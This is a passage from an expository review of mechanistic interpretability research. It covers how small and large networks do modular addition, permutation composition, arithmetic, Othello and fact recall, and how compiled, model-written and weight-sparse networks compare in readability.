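McCracken and colleagues go further and propose one description for all the networks, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer in a similar but less precise way, to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and all the frequencies together leave only one candidate. When they replaced every neuron in their attention-free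 networks with a fitted combination of simple waves, accuracy stayed at 100%, even with four layers.

The description covers so many networks because it doesn't specify how each clue comes about, which also makes it less useful to someone who wants to check every step. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about p/2 frequencies, and that adding either a layer or trainable embeddings reduces this to a handful. They could not explain the change.

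### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tried to extend the method for modular addition to other operations. Their main example was the 120 permutations of five objects. The full table of results from applying any two in turn has 14,400 entries. A network is trained on part of the table and has to learn the rule to fill in the rest correctly. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, notes that the test pairs are new combinations of permutations that already appear in training.

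In this account, the network represents each permutation as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to carrying out two permutations in turn. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c. If c is right, this gives the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place. The trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, is largest for the identity, so it can serve as the score. For rotations, which are also matrices, this method becomes the four steps for modular addition.

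Chughtai and colleagues found that two kinds of matrix representation explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Using only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. They also reported finding the product matrices in the activations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where a single number tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. Instead, each neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each of certain sets of permutations called cosets. One coset, for example, is all the permutations that take a particular object to a particular place.

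In their account, a neuron helps to check whether the combined permutation takes, say, the fifth object to the first place:

1. The permutation that comes first moves the object to one of five places. It contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place.
2. The permutation that comes second moves whatever is in one of the five places to the target. It contributes that place's number with the opposite sign.
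3. If the two places match, the contributions cancel and the neuron gives 0. If they don't match, the total is positive or negative.

The rectifier also turns negative totals into 0, so one neuron outputs 0 for some mismatches, and a second neuron with reversed signs is needed to detect them. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

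The account led to two unusual predictions. The first was that reversing the signs of both contributions would do no harm, because they would still cancel. Accuracy stayed at 100% when both were reversed and fell to 0% when only one was. The second was that replacing the rectifier with an absolute value would help, because negative totals would no longer be set to zero. This change reduced the loss from about 2 × 10^−6 to 4 × 10^−13.

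The scores alone could hardly have settled the dispute, because both accounts can predict the same scores. If a matrix represents a permutation by showing where each object goes, its trace is the number of objects that stay in place. For the combined permutation followed by the inverse of c, this is the number of objects that the combined permutation and c take to the same place. The coset account counts the same objects, so a network that only counts matches can produce scores that look like the result of matrix multiplication.

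Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts had described single neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. For permutations of five objects, the network's weights contain five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each permutation shuffles these points. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of points has at least one neuron. Each pair's neurons lower the scores of the possible answers by different amounts. The neurons that would lower the right answer's score the most output 0, so the right answer keeps the highest score.

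This also explained the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The more common one needs only 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) rather than relying on interventions. The method is based on the idea that a good explanation of a network should make it possible to prove a high accuracy with much less calculation than running the network on every input. Running every input proves how accurate a small network is without any understanding of it, but the proof is long. Proving that at least 0% of the answers are right takes no calculation, but gives no information about the network.

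The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the proof treats the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out as if they always pushed towards a wrong answer. A bad explanation therefore leads to a low guarantee, but the guarantee is still true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists as an advantage that this method tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

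Gross and colleagues tried reading the weights of 151 transformers as an algorithm. Each network was trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and had one attention head, no layer of neurons, and 8,320 weights. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, and copies what it attends to into the output. For example, if the two largest numbers are 50 and 48, 50 gets about twelve times as much attention as 48, and the network outputs 50.

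| What the proof relies on | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The account of attention as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in how it adds up worst cases | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them, so the proof can skip most inputs. The proofs that need less computation also use the fact that attention grows with the size of a number. All the proofs apply to the same networks, whose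 true accuracy is 99.92% on average, so the gap between true and guaranteed accuracy shows how much of the networks' behaviour the explanation does not account for.

Small errors account for much of the difficulty. In the matrix that controls attention, the pattern "pay more attention to larger numbers" is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, and the rest looks like noise. But that matrix is the product of several others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. In the real networks the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but the researchers knew no way to show this except by multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that this often has no short explanation that a person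 could understand.

The problem is probably worse in larger networks because they multiply many more matrices. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work use a weaker standard that assumes typical errors instead of the worst possible ones.

For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an ideal version of a network that follows their explanation exactly. The ideal version treats all inputs alike, so a single run is enough to check it. The program then calculates how far the real network could differ from the ideal one. This took 0.75 seconds on average across 100 trained networks, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half.

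Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks, for example, some pairs of points lacked their neuron. The failures showed the researchers which networks they did not yet understand. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it only weakly. By contrast, a high guarantee from a proof is strong evidence that an explanation is right, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that someone turned a partly correct explanation into a proof too cautiously. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with the coset account.

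### Why these networks were readable

Stander and colleagues list their advantages over people who study ordinary models. Their networks were small and could be run on every possible input, and every question had one correct answer. Mathematicians had also long studied permutations, so the researchers could compare each neuron with a complete list of candidates. The group of permutations of five objects has 156 subgroups, and a computer could check which fitted a neuron best. The waves of a Fourier transform provided a similar list for modular addition.

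Without such a list, the weights would have been much harder to interpret. In the modular addition network, a neuron's weights rise and fall irregularly from one number to the next. To see them as a smooth wave, someone has to think of reordering the numbers.

Even with these advantages, progress was slow. The first account of the permutation networks appeared in February 2023, and twenty months later Wu and colleagues could explain only about half the networks they trained. Researchers were still revising the account of modular addition at the end of 2025. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and think larger models will require automated methods.

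## Networks written or trained to be readable

Researchers can choose a network's structure in advance instead of working it out after training. They either write the weights from a plan or train the network under a rule that leaves each neuron only a few connections. Such networks let researchers see how much readability depends on structure when size stays the same.

### A program compiled into a transformer

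Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations work on each token separately, like a layer of neurons. Others select certain tokens and average a value over them, like an attention head.

Their main example calculates, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

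1. Write 1 at every position that has an "x", and 0 everywhere else.
2. From each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

For the text x, a, c, x, this gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons carries out step 1 and one attention head carries out steps 2 and 3. The residual stream has 14 numbers per token, and the compiler labels all of them. Twelve describe the input, one holds the result of step 1, and one holds the answer.

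Tracr gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, which wastes space. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the 14 numbers, leaving all the other weights alone, and found that six were enough. They also compressed a program that sorts numbers. The smaller network still sorted almost perfectly, but its method had changed slightly, even though the training penalised any departure from the original's layer outputs. The original recorded where each number should go by switching on one of several entries, while the compressed one seemed to use the size of a single entry. If so little training can move a network away from the method in its source code, it is not surprising that ordinary training rarely produces anything like a program.

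Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will compile a full language model this way. RASP cannot express rules that only make a word somewhat more likely, and somebody would first have to write the program.

### A Breakout network translated back into code

Language models can now do something similar without a compiler. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had written a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Astra wrote every weight in a single reply and could not run code. The network receives a 10 × 10 board as 600 numbers, has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and chooses among six actions. It has 20,486 weights, counting biases, and only 815 are nonzero.

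Goworek and colleagues report that the network uses only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks, but a person could play quite well by the same rules.

This network has as many weights as the trained one described earlier, which used nearly all of its weights. The written network's non-zero weights have a median size of 10 and go up to 1,000, while all the trained network's weights are below 9 in size. The large weights make the second layer's neurons switch fully on or off, so a reader can describe each neuron as a yes-or-no condition.

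To test whether the weights contained the plan, Goworek and colleagues asked two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to each translate the network into Python. The models had the weights and the game's source code, and could analyse the weights with code, but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game. They finished in about four and six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and the models' account of the neurons matched the design Astra had given when it wrote them. Both models also produced matching programs when they knew nothing about the game.

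The ban on running the network was only an instruction, though another AI agent later found no breach. Goworek and colleagues report no similar attempt to read the trained network, so nobody has measured how much harder that would be. Still, 20,486 weights were not too many to read when their structure was simple.

Readable networks can also play badly. The same two models translated three weaker Breakout networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1 points, and the translations reproduced all the networks' mistakes.

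The MIT comparison makes written networks look better than they are. Astra's network scored 517 on Breakout, against 25 for a network of the same design that learned by trial and error, but Goworek and colleagues think the MIT team probably tuned its training poorly. They cite other researchers who reached about 679 with the same training method, though perhaps under different conditions. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the MIT post also left out an obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a Python program instead, it scored 696, while its networks averaged 457. Someone who already has a readable strategy for the game therefore has little reason to put it into weights.

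### Tasks without a known program

People usually train networks for tasks they can't write down as rules. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as picking out the important lines in a computer's log and ranking search results by what the user meant.

Goworek and colleagues tried one such task, recognising handwritten digits. Astra again had to write all the weights in one reply. The network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and Astra could not look at any of the images. It gave the first layer detectors for strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and had the second layer match these against several ways of drawing each digit. The three networks it wrote classified 49.6% of the test images correctly on average. They recognised 74–86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17–23% of the 9s. A network of the same size trained on 60,000 images classified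 96.7% correctly.

Much of Astra's shortfall seems to come from having no data, so these results may not mean that digit recognition has no short procedure. A third method, a template classifier, averages the training images of each digit and matches a new image to the closest of the ten averages. It scored 82.0%. Its procedure is easier to follow than Astra's, and anyone can look at the average images, but nobody could work out their 7,840 pixel values from a general idea of what digits look like.

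The gap between 82% and 97% is better evidence that a short procedure may not exist. The trained network presumably gained those points by adjusting to many less typical ways of writing each digit, a long tail like the one Lillicrap and Kording describe for Go. But one task and three written networks can't establish this, and a readable method that scores much higher than 82% may well exist.

Facts raise a similar problem, because a simple program can need complex knowledge. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked language models to build systems that answer multiple-choice science questions. Each model received ten sample questions and could choose the design. All the models chose a table of facts with a fixed lookup method. Claude Opus 5.5's first version had 4,288 rows, each made from a sentence the model had written.

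That version answers "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?" by multiplying how well each row matches the question by how well it matches each option. The row for "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" scores 70 for "hollow bones", while the best rows for the wrong options score 13 to 22. The full system got 50.8% of the questions right, and using only the best row for each option gave 49.1%, so a reader can usually trace an answer to one sentence. A person could read all the sentences in under three hours if most are about as long as the one on hollow bones.

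When Claude wrote the same facts into a transformer, the transformer answered fewer questions correctly than a keyword search of the sentences. Ok and Lee suggest that the facts interfere with one another because a transformer spreads each fact over many numbers that other facts also use. Removing a sentence from the table, which kept the facts separate, changed about one answer in the whole test, but edits to the transformer did not reliably stay local.

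After four rounds of improvements, the best version of the table reached 54.4% accuracy, while a small pretrained language model fine-tuned on similar questions reached 82.1%.

### Training with most weights set to zero

Training can supply knowledge that nobody knows how to write down, so some researchers still train their networks but restrict the form of the result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to zero. After each training step, their program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, typically over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

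A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with hundreds of others, so training is more likely to give each concept its own neuron. Readers also don't have to explain weights that are zero, but the positions of the remaining weights carry information. If one weight in a thousand survives, recording the position of each survivor takes about 11 bits, more than the few bits that a weight stores in the memorisation experiments. Much of the content has moved from the sizes of the weights to the pattern of connections, which a person can follow more easily.

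To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

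In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark, and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
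4. A positive value there makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This is a sensible way to do the task. The circuit works when the rest of the network stays fixed, and the model does badly without it. Reading it from the weights alone would be somewhat harder, because its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network and the task uses only nine. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

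Another circuit is just as readable but less sensible. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It averages the open brackets over all the tokens so far, where a person would count them, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an extra open bracket in a comment beforehand.

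### Whether the circuits show what the model does

Searching for the smallest circuit can also produce a tidy but wrong explanation. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

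Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A normal model wouldn't do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten parts. Some parts also changed their meaning when Drori removed the rest of the network. For example, one responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

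Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. Many of the circuits it found did this, and they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have used a better method.

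The criticism applies less directly to the circuit for quotation marks, because Drori replaced the removed parts with zeros instead of their average activations. Using zeros gives smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Drori also says the results are evidence against the search method, not against training with few weights. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests, which require any two values that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable.

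In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. When tested on new text, the rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. This supports the claim that sparse training makes weights more readable. However, a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does, and most non-zero weights in the sparse models have no rule that held up.

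### Whether readability can be bought at scale

The best evidence that larger networks could be readable comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues. When they widened the layers but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. Setting more weights to zero at a fixed total size also shrank the circuits, but it made the models less capable.

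Limiting the number of active neurons may harm a model's predictions less than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, only eight of which can be active for any token. A language model described 100 of the neurons and used each description to guess which new texts would activate that neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For 15 of 16 example predictions, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it.

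The ordinary model in that comparison had an eighth as many neurons, so the difference in size was moderate. From 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same loss. However, their largest models were tiny. Their method also makes neurons easier to name without reducing the number of weights per neuron, and each neuron still takes input from 256 numbers.

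Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but part of the extra computation comes from the hardware, because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a few weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore think it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way.

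They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reported in November 2026. Reading even ten million weights at one a second would take 116 days without a break. The behaviours that people most want to understand may also need much larger circuits. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's 2025 forum post about the work, noted that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Forcing weights to zero can remove only unnecessary complexity, so it can't shorten knowledge that inherently needs a long description.

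A less demanding approach is to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with simple maps that convert the activations of one into those of the other. They changed the value in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then applied the corresponding change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of predicting a single mark rose steeply. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect.

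They suggest training such a sparse partner for an advanced model on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusing requests. This would take much less computing power than covering everything the model can do, but it would leave the rest of the model unread.

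## Tasks where a network has learned many small rules or stored facts

The networks that add by rotation use a method that can be described in four steps. Other networks may have no short method, so even a perfect reading of their weights would be a long list. The list could contain rules, such as "if both numbers are odd, favour an even answer", or facts, such as which sport an athlete plays.

### Subtraction with thousands of small rules

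In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how general-purpose language models do arithmetic. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. To find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, they replaced one part's activations with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed.

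In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads and the layers of neurons accounted for 96% of the model's performance. The answer took shape in the second half of the network, where 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough. That is about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, or 3,200 for each of the four operations. For 226 − 68, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Neurons in the first layer add basic information about each number. One responds to numbers over 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68.
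2. Three attention heads copy the first number, the minus sign and the second number to the position of the equals sign.
3. Later neurons respond to patterns in the whole problem. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.
4. Many small increases like this add up, and 158 gets the highest score.

To see how step 4 can work, suppose that only three rules apply. One adds a point to results from 150 to 180, one adds a point to results that end in 8, and one adds a point to results with a 5 in the tens place. Then 158 scores 3, while 155, 168 and 258 score 2. The real network has far more rules, and their effects differ in strength.

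Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program to match neurons with rules about ranges, remainders, digits and pairs of equal numbers. It accepted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this fairly loose standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule. Setting all the neurons for one rule to zero lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The rules therefore describe something the model uses, but usually only approximately.

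Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. The researchers had expected that the model might fail where too few rules applied. In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of rules built up gradually over training, without the kind of late jump seen in grokking.

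If each rule took 15 words, the 3,200 rules for subtraction would fill 48,000 words, which an average reader could finish in under three and a half hours. The list is short enough to read, but it is less clear whether someone who read it would understand how the model subtracts.

### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose written explanation of 36 + 59 described carrying the 1, seems to use a tidier combination. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* using a replacement model. They trained its 30 million artificial units to imitate the original's layers of neurons, keeping only a few active at a time so that each would be easier to label.

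On one route, a unit for "add something near 57" feeds one for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". On the other route, units for the last digits 6 and 9 feed one for "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Choosing the nearest number with the right last digit gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it, so a person can see why the method works.

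Neither route carries a 1. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model's explanation doesn't match its method because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learning to add gave it no description of its own method.

The step from 6 and 9 to a last digit of 5 is an entry in a table of one-digit sums. The model also uses this entry outside arithmetic problems. To complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which started in 1960, it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. Replacing the unit for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Because one entry serves arithmetic, citations and columns of figures, the full list is shorter than it would be with a separate rule for each task.

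The account is an example chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what happens in the model. Interventions on the original model supported the main steps, but the units the account describes are parts of the replacement model.

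### Many rules or one rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied Llama3.1-8B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues had found lists of rules in the last two. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that all three models use a version of the clock method. The models represent each number from 0 to 99 on a kind of helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

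To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 10, the model would add 216 and 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, the same direction as 180, the position of the last digit 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their total of 342 is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this larger circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so with some noise it would give the approximate size of the sum. The two circles could do much the same jobs as the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

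When the researchers replaced GPT-J's activations with positions on the fitted helix, the model kept most of its ability to find the sum. When they replaced the inputs to its 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, it kept about 75% of its performance. But they could not find how the layers turn the positions of a and b into the position of a + b, so the short account is missing the step that does the adding.

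The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron whose input is a wave that repeats every ten numbers will be most active for numbers with a particular last digit, so the sorting program would record it as a rule about last digits. A wave that repeats every two numbers would look like a rule about even and odd numbers. If most of the 3,200 rules came from waves like these, a reader could replace them with a description of the circles and a table of each neuron's settings.

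Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods in the same model. Later research has not settled the matter. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compares explanations of how models judge which of two quantities is larger. It favours rules of thumb but does not rule out exact calculation alongside them.

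### Local rules for Othello

In the board game Othello, players capture a line of opposing discs by trapping it between a new disc and one they already have. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights that researchers trained on lists of random legal moves. It predicts which moves will be legal next with over 99% accuracy, although nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board.

OthelloGPT's activations record the board, including whose disc is on each square. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found a record of the board in all seven language models they trained on Othello. OthelloGPT first updates the board and then works out the legal moves, much as a person would, but researchers found in 2024 that it relies on many local rules within these two stages.

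Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one such rule in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, but it doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4. It fails if the player about to move owns every other disc in that line and the opponent captured along a different line. Other neurons then have to correct the mistake.

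To find more rules, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. Each path through a tree had at most four questions, about who owns a square, where the last move was or which discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model's accuracy stayed high when they replaced well-explained neurons with their trees, even throughout several layers.

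They also switched off the neurons for a particular line of discs that made a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different line made the move legal. The rules matter where predicted, but the model could usually still find the move without them, so the trees must be missing other mechanisms.

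Othello has a short rule for legal moves: an empty square is legal if a straight line from it crosses one or more opposing discs and then reaches one of the player's own. Writing this rule out for every playable square, direction and length of line gives 960 separate patterns. A person can apply the one rule repeatedly, but a forward pass has no loop, so a network that holds the whole board in one list of numbers needs weights for each place where it checks the rule.

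Much of a long list could therefore be copies of one rule. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes captures in this way, with a rule for each combination of a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip. A reader could learn that pattern once and have a program check which neurons fit it. The neuron for A4 and the half of layer 5 that the small trees explain poorly would not fit, and they make up the part of the list that is hard to shorten.

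### Looking up which sport an athlete plays

No rule connects people's names with the sports they play. A team at Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B completes sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and found three stages:

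1. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together on its last token.
2. Five layers of neurons convert the name into a set of activations from which a simple weighted sum gives the sport.
3. Later attention heads copy the sport to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

These steps are sensible, and the researchers confirmed them. They then tried to explain how the weights carry out the second step, but largely failed.

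The researchers found evidence against their simplest hypothesis, that certain neurons detect "Michael" together with "Jordan" and directly output every fact the model has stored about him. If that were true, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. When the researchers disrupted neurons one at a time, they found little overlap between the neurons that mattered for different facts. The layers also depended on one another's results, which a single-step lookup would not require.

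Nanda and colleagues next considered whether the early layers scramble each name into a unique code that later layers look up. They think this idea has some truth in it but is false in its pure form. Scrambling would keep the model from classing someone called Michael Duncan as a basketball player just because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are. If the pure form were true, the activations should give no hint of the sport until the scrambling is finished, but a simple classifier predicted the sport better after each layer.

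They came to think there may be little more to find. A network that calculates has meaningful intermediate values because the same value helps with many inputs. When adding x + y + z, for example, the partial sum x + y is useful whatever the value of z. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a network recall that George Brett played baseball, so there is no shared step for it to learn.

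In the fourth post in the series, the same team at Google DeepMind argues that someone interpreting a network that purely memorises can expect to find only parts of the input, such as "the first name is George", and rough early versions of the answer. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers, and found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia.

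This argument gives a reason not to expect readable steps, but it doesn't rule them out. A network could store each athlete in a separate neuron, which would be easy to read, but that would waste neurons, and training doesn't reward readability. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the lookup layers as a table and studying how later layers use their output. They count their failure as evidence against the hope of reading everything in a model, and in a later review of the project Nanda called the results "fairly negative".

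A commenter on the post gives the extreme example of a canary string, a random string that people put in a document so they can later tell whether a model trained on it. A model that can recite the string has memorised something with no structure. The commenter hopes that the reasoning people most want to check does not depend much on this kind of memorisation.

### Facts stored in a known layout

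*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) is more hopeful about the form in which weights store facts. It argues that even when no single neuron holds an association, the weights still contain associations between directions, which are particular mixtures of many activations. In its example, a direction for Michael Jordan retrieves "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player".

Nanda and colleagues' results do not rule this out, since their first test looked for facts in single neurons, and they too could read the sport from a mixture of activations after the lookup. But the Jordan example is idealised. To show that the lookup is readable, someone would have to extract the associations from a real model's weights and predict the effect of changing one.

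Researchers can write weights that have a readable layout. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a design that uses three neurons for each pair of a subject and a possible answer. The correct answer scores 4 and every other answer scores at most 1. For 1,500 athletes and three sports, the design uses 13,500 neurons, and a reader looking up Tim Duncan's sport would need to check only nine of them.

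Trained networks pack facts much more tightly. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports that experiments consistently find that the storage trained models need grows no faster with the number of facts than the theoretical best. The paper therefore looks for designs that come close to this rate. An earlier version of the work, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), had already improved on previous designs and made its layers usable inside a transformer.

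If a network used a tight design of this kind, a person could read the recipe in a few lines, and a program could use it to retrieve any fact, even if every weight contributed to many facts. That would be a good outcome for a large store of knowledge, but trained networks may store facts equally well without following such a recipe.

### Sound rules in an unsound whole

A list of facts is long because the world contains many unrelated facts. If the three sports are equally common and unrelated to the names, recording the sports of 1,500 athletes takes at least about 2,400 bits in any system. Arithmetic is different because a page of instructions covers every subtraction. If a network uses thousands of rules for subtraction, either its method is untidy or its architecture has to repeat one rule in many places.

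A faithful description has to keep the untidy list rather than replace it with the schoolbook method. Saying "it subtracts" is enough to predict most of Llama3-8B's answers, but not which ones the model gets wrong or what happens when someone switches off the neurons for results between 150 and 180.

Each rule in such a list can be reasonable even if the whole list is not. For example, it is reasonable to favour numbers between 150 and 180 when the result lies in that range. But a person who had approved all 3,200 rules would still not know whether 158 gets the most points, because that depends on how many points each rule gives. The last step is to add up the points and take the number with the highest total, and the only way to judge that step is to do the sums. The two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are easier to accept because the correct answer follows from them if the estimate is close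 enough.

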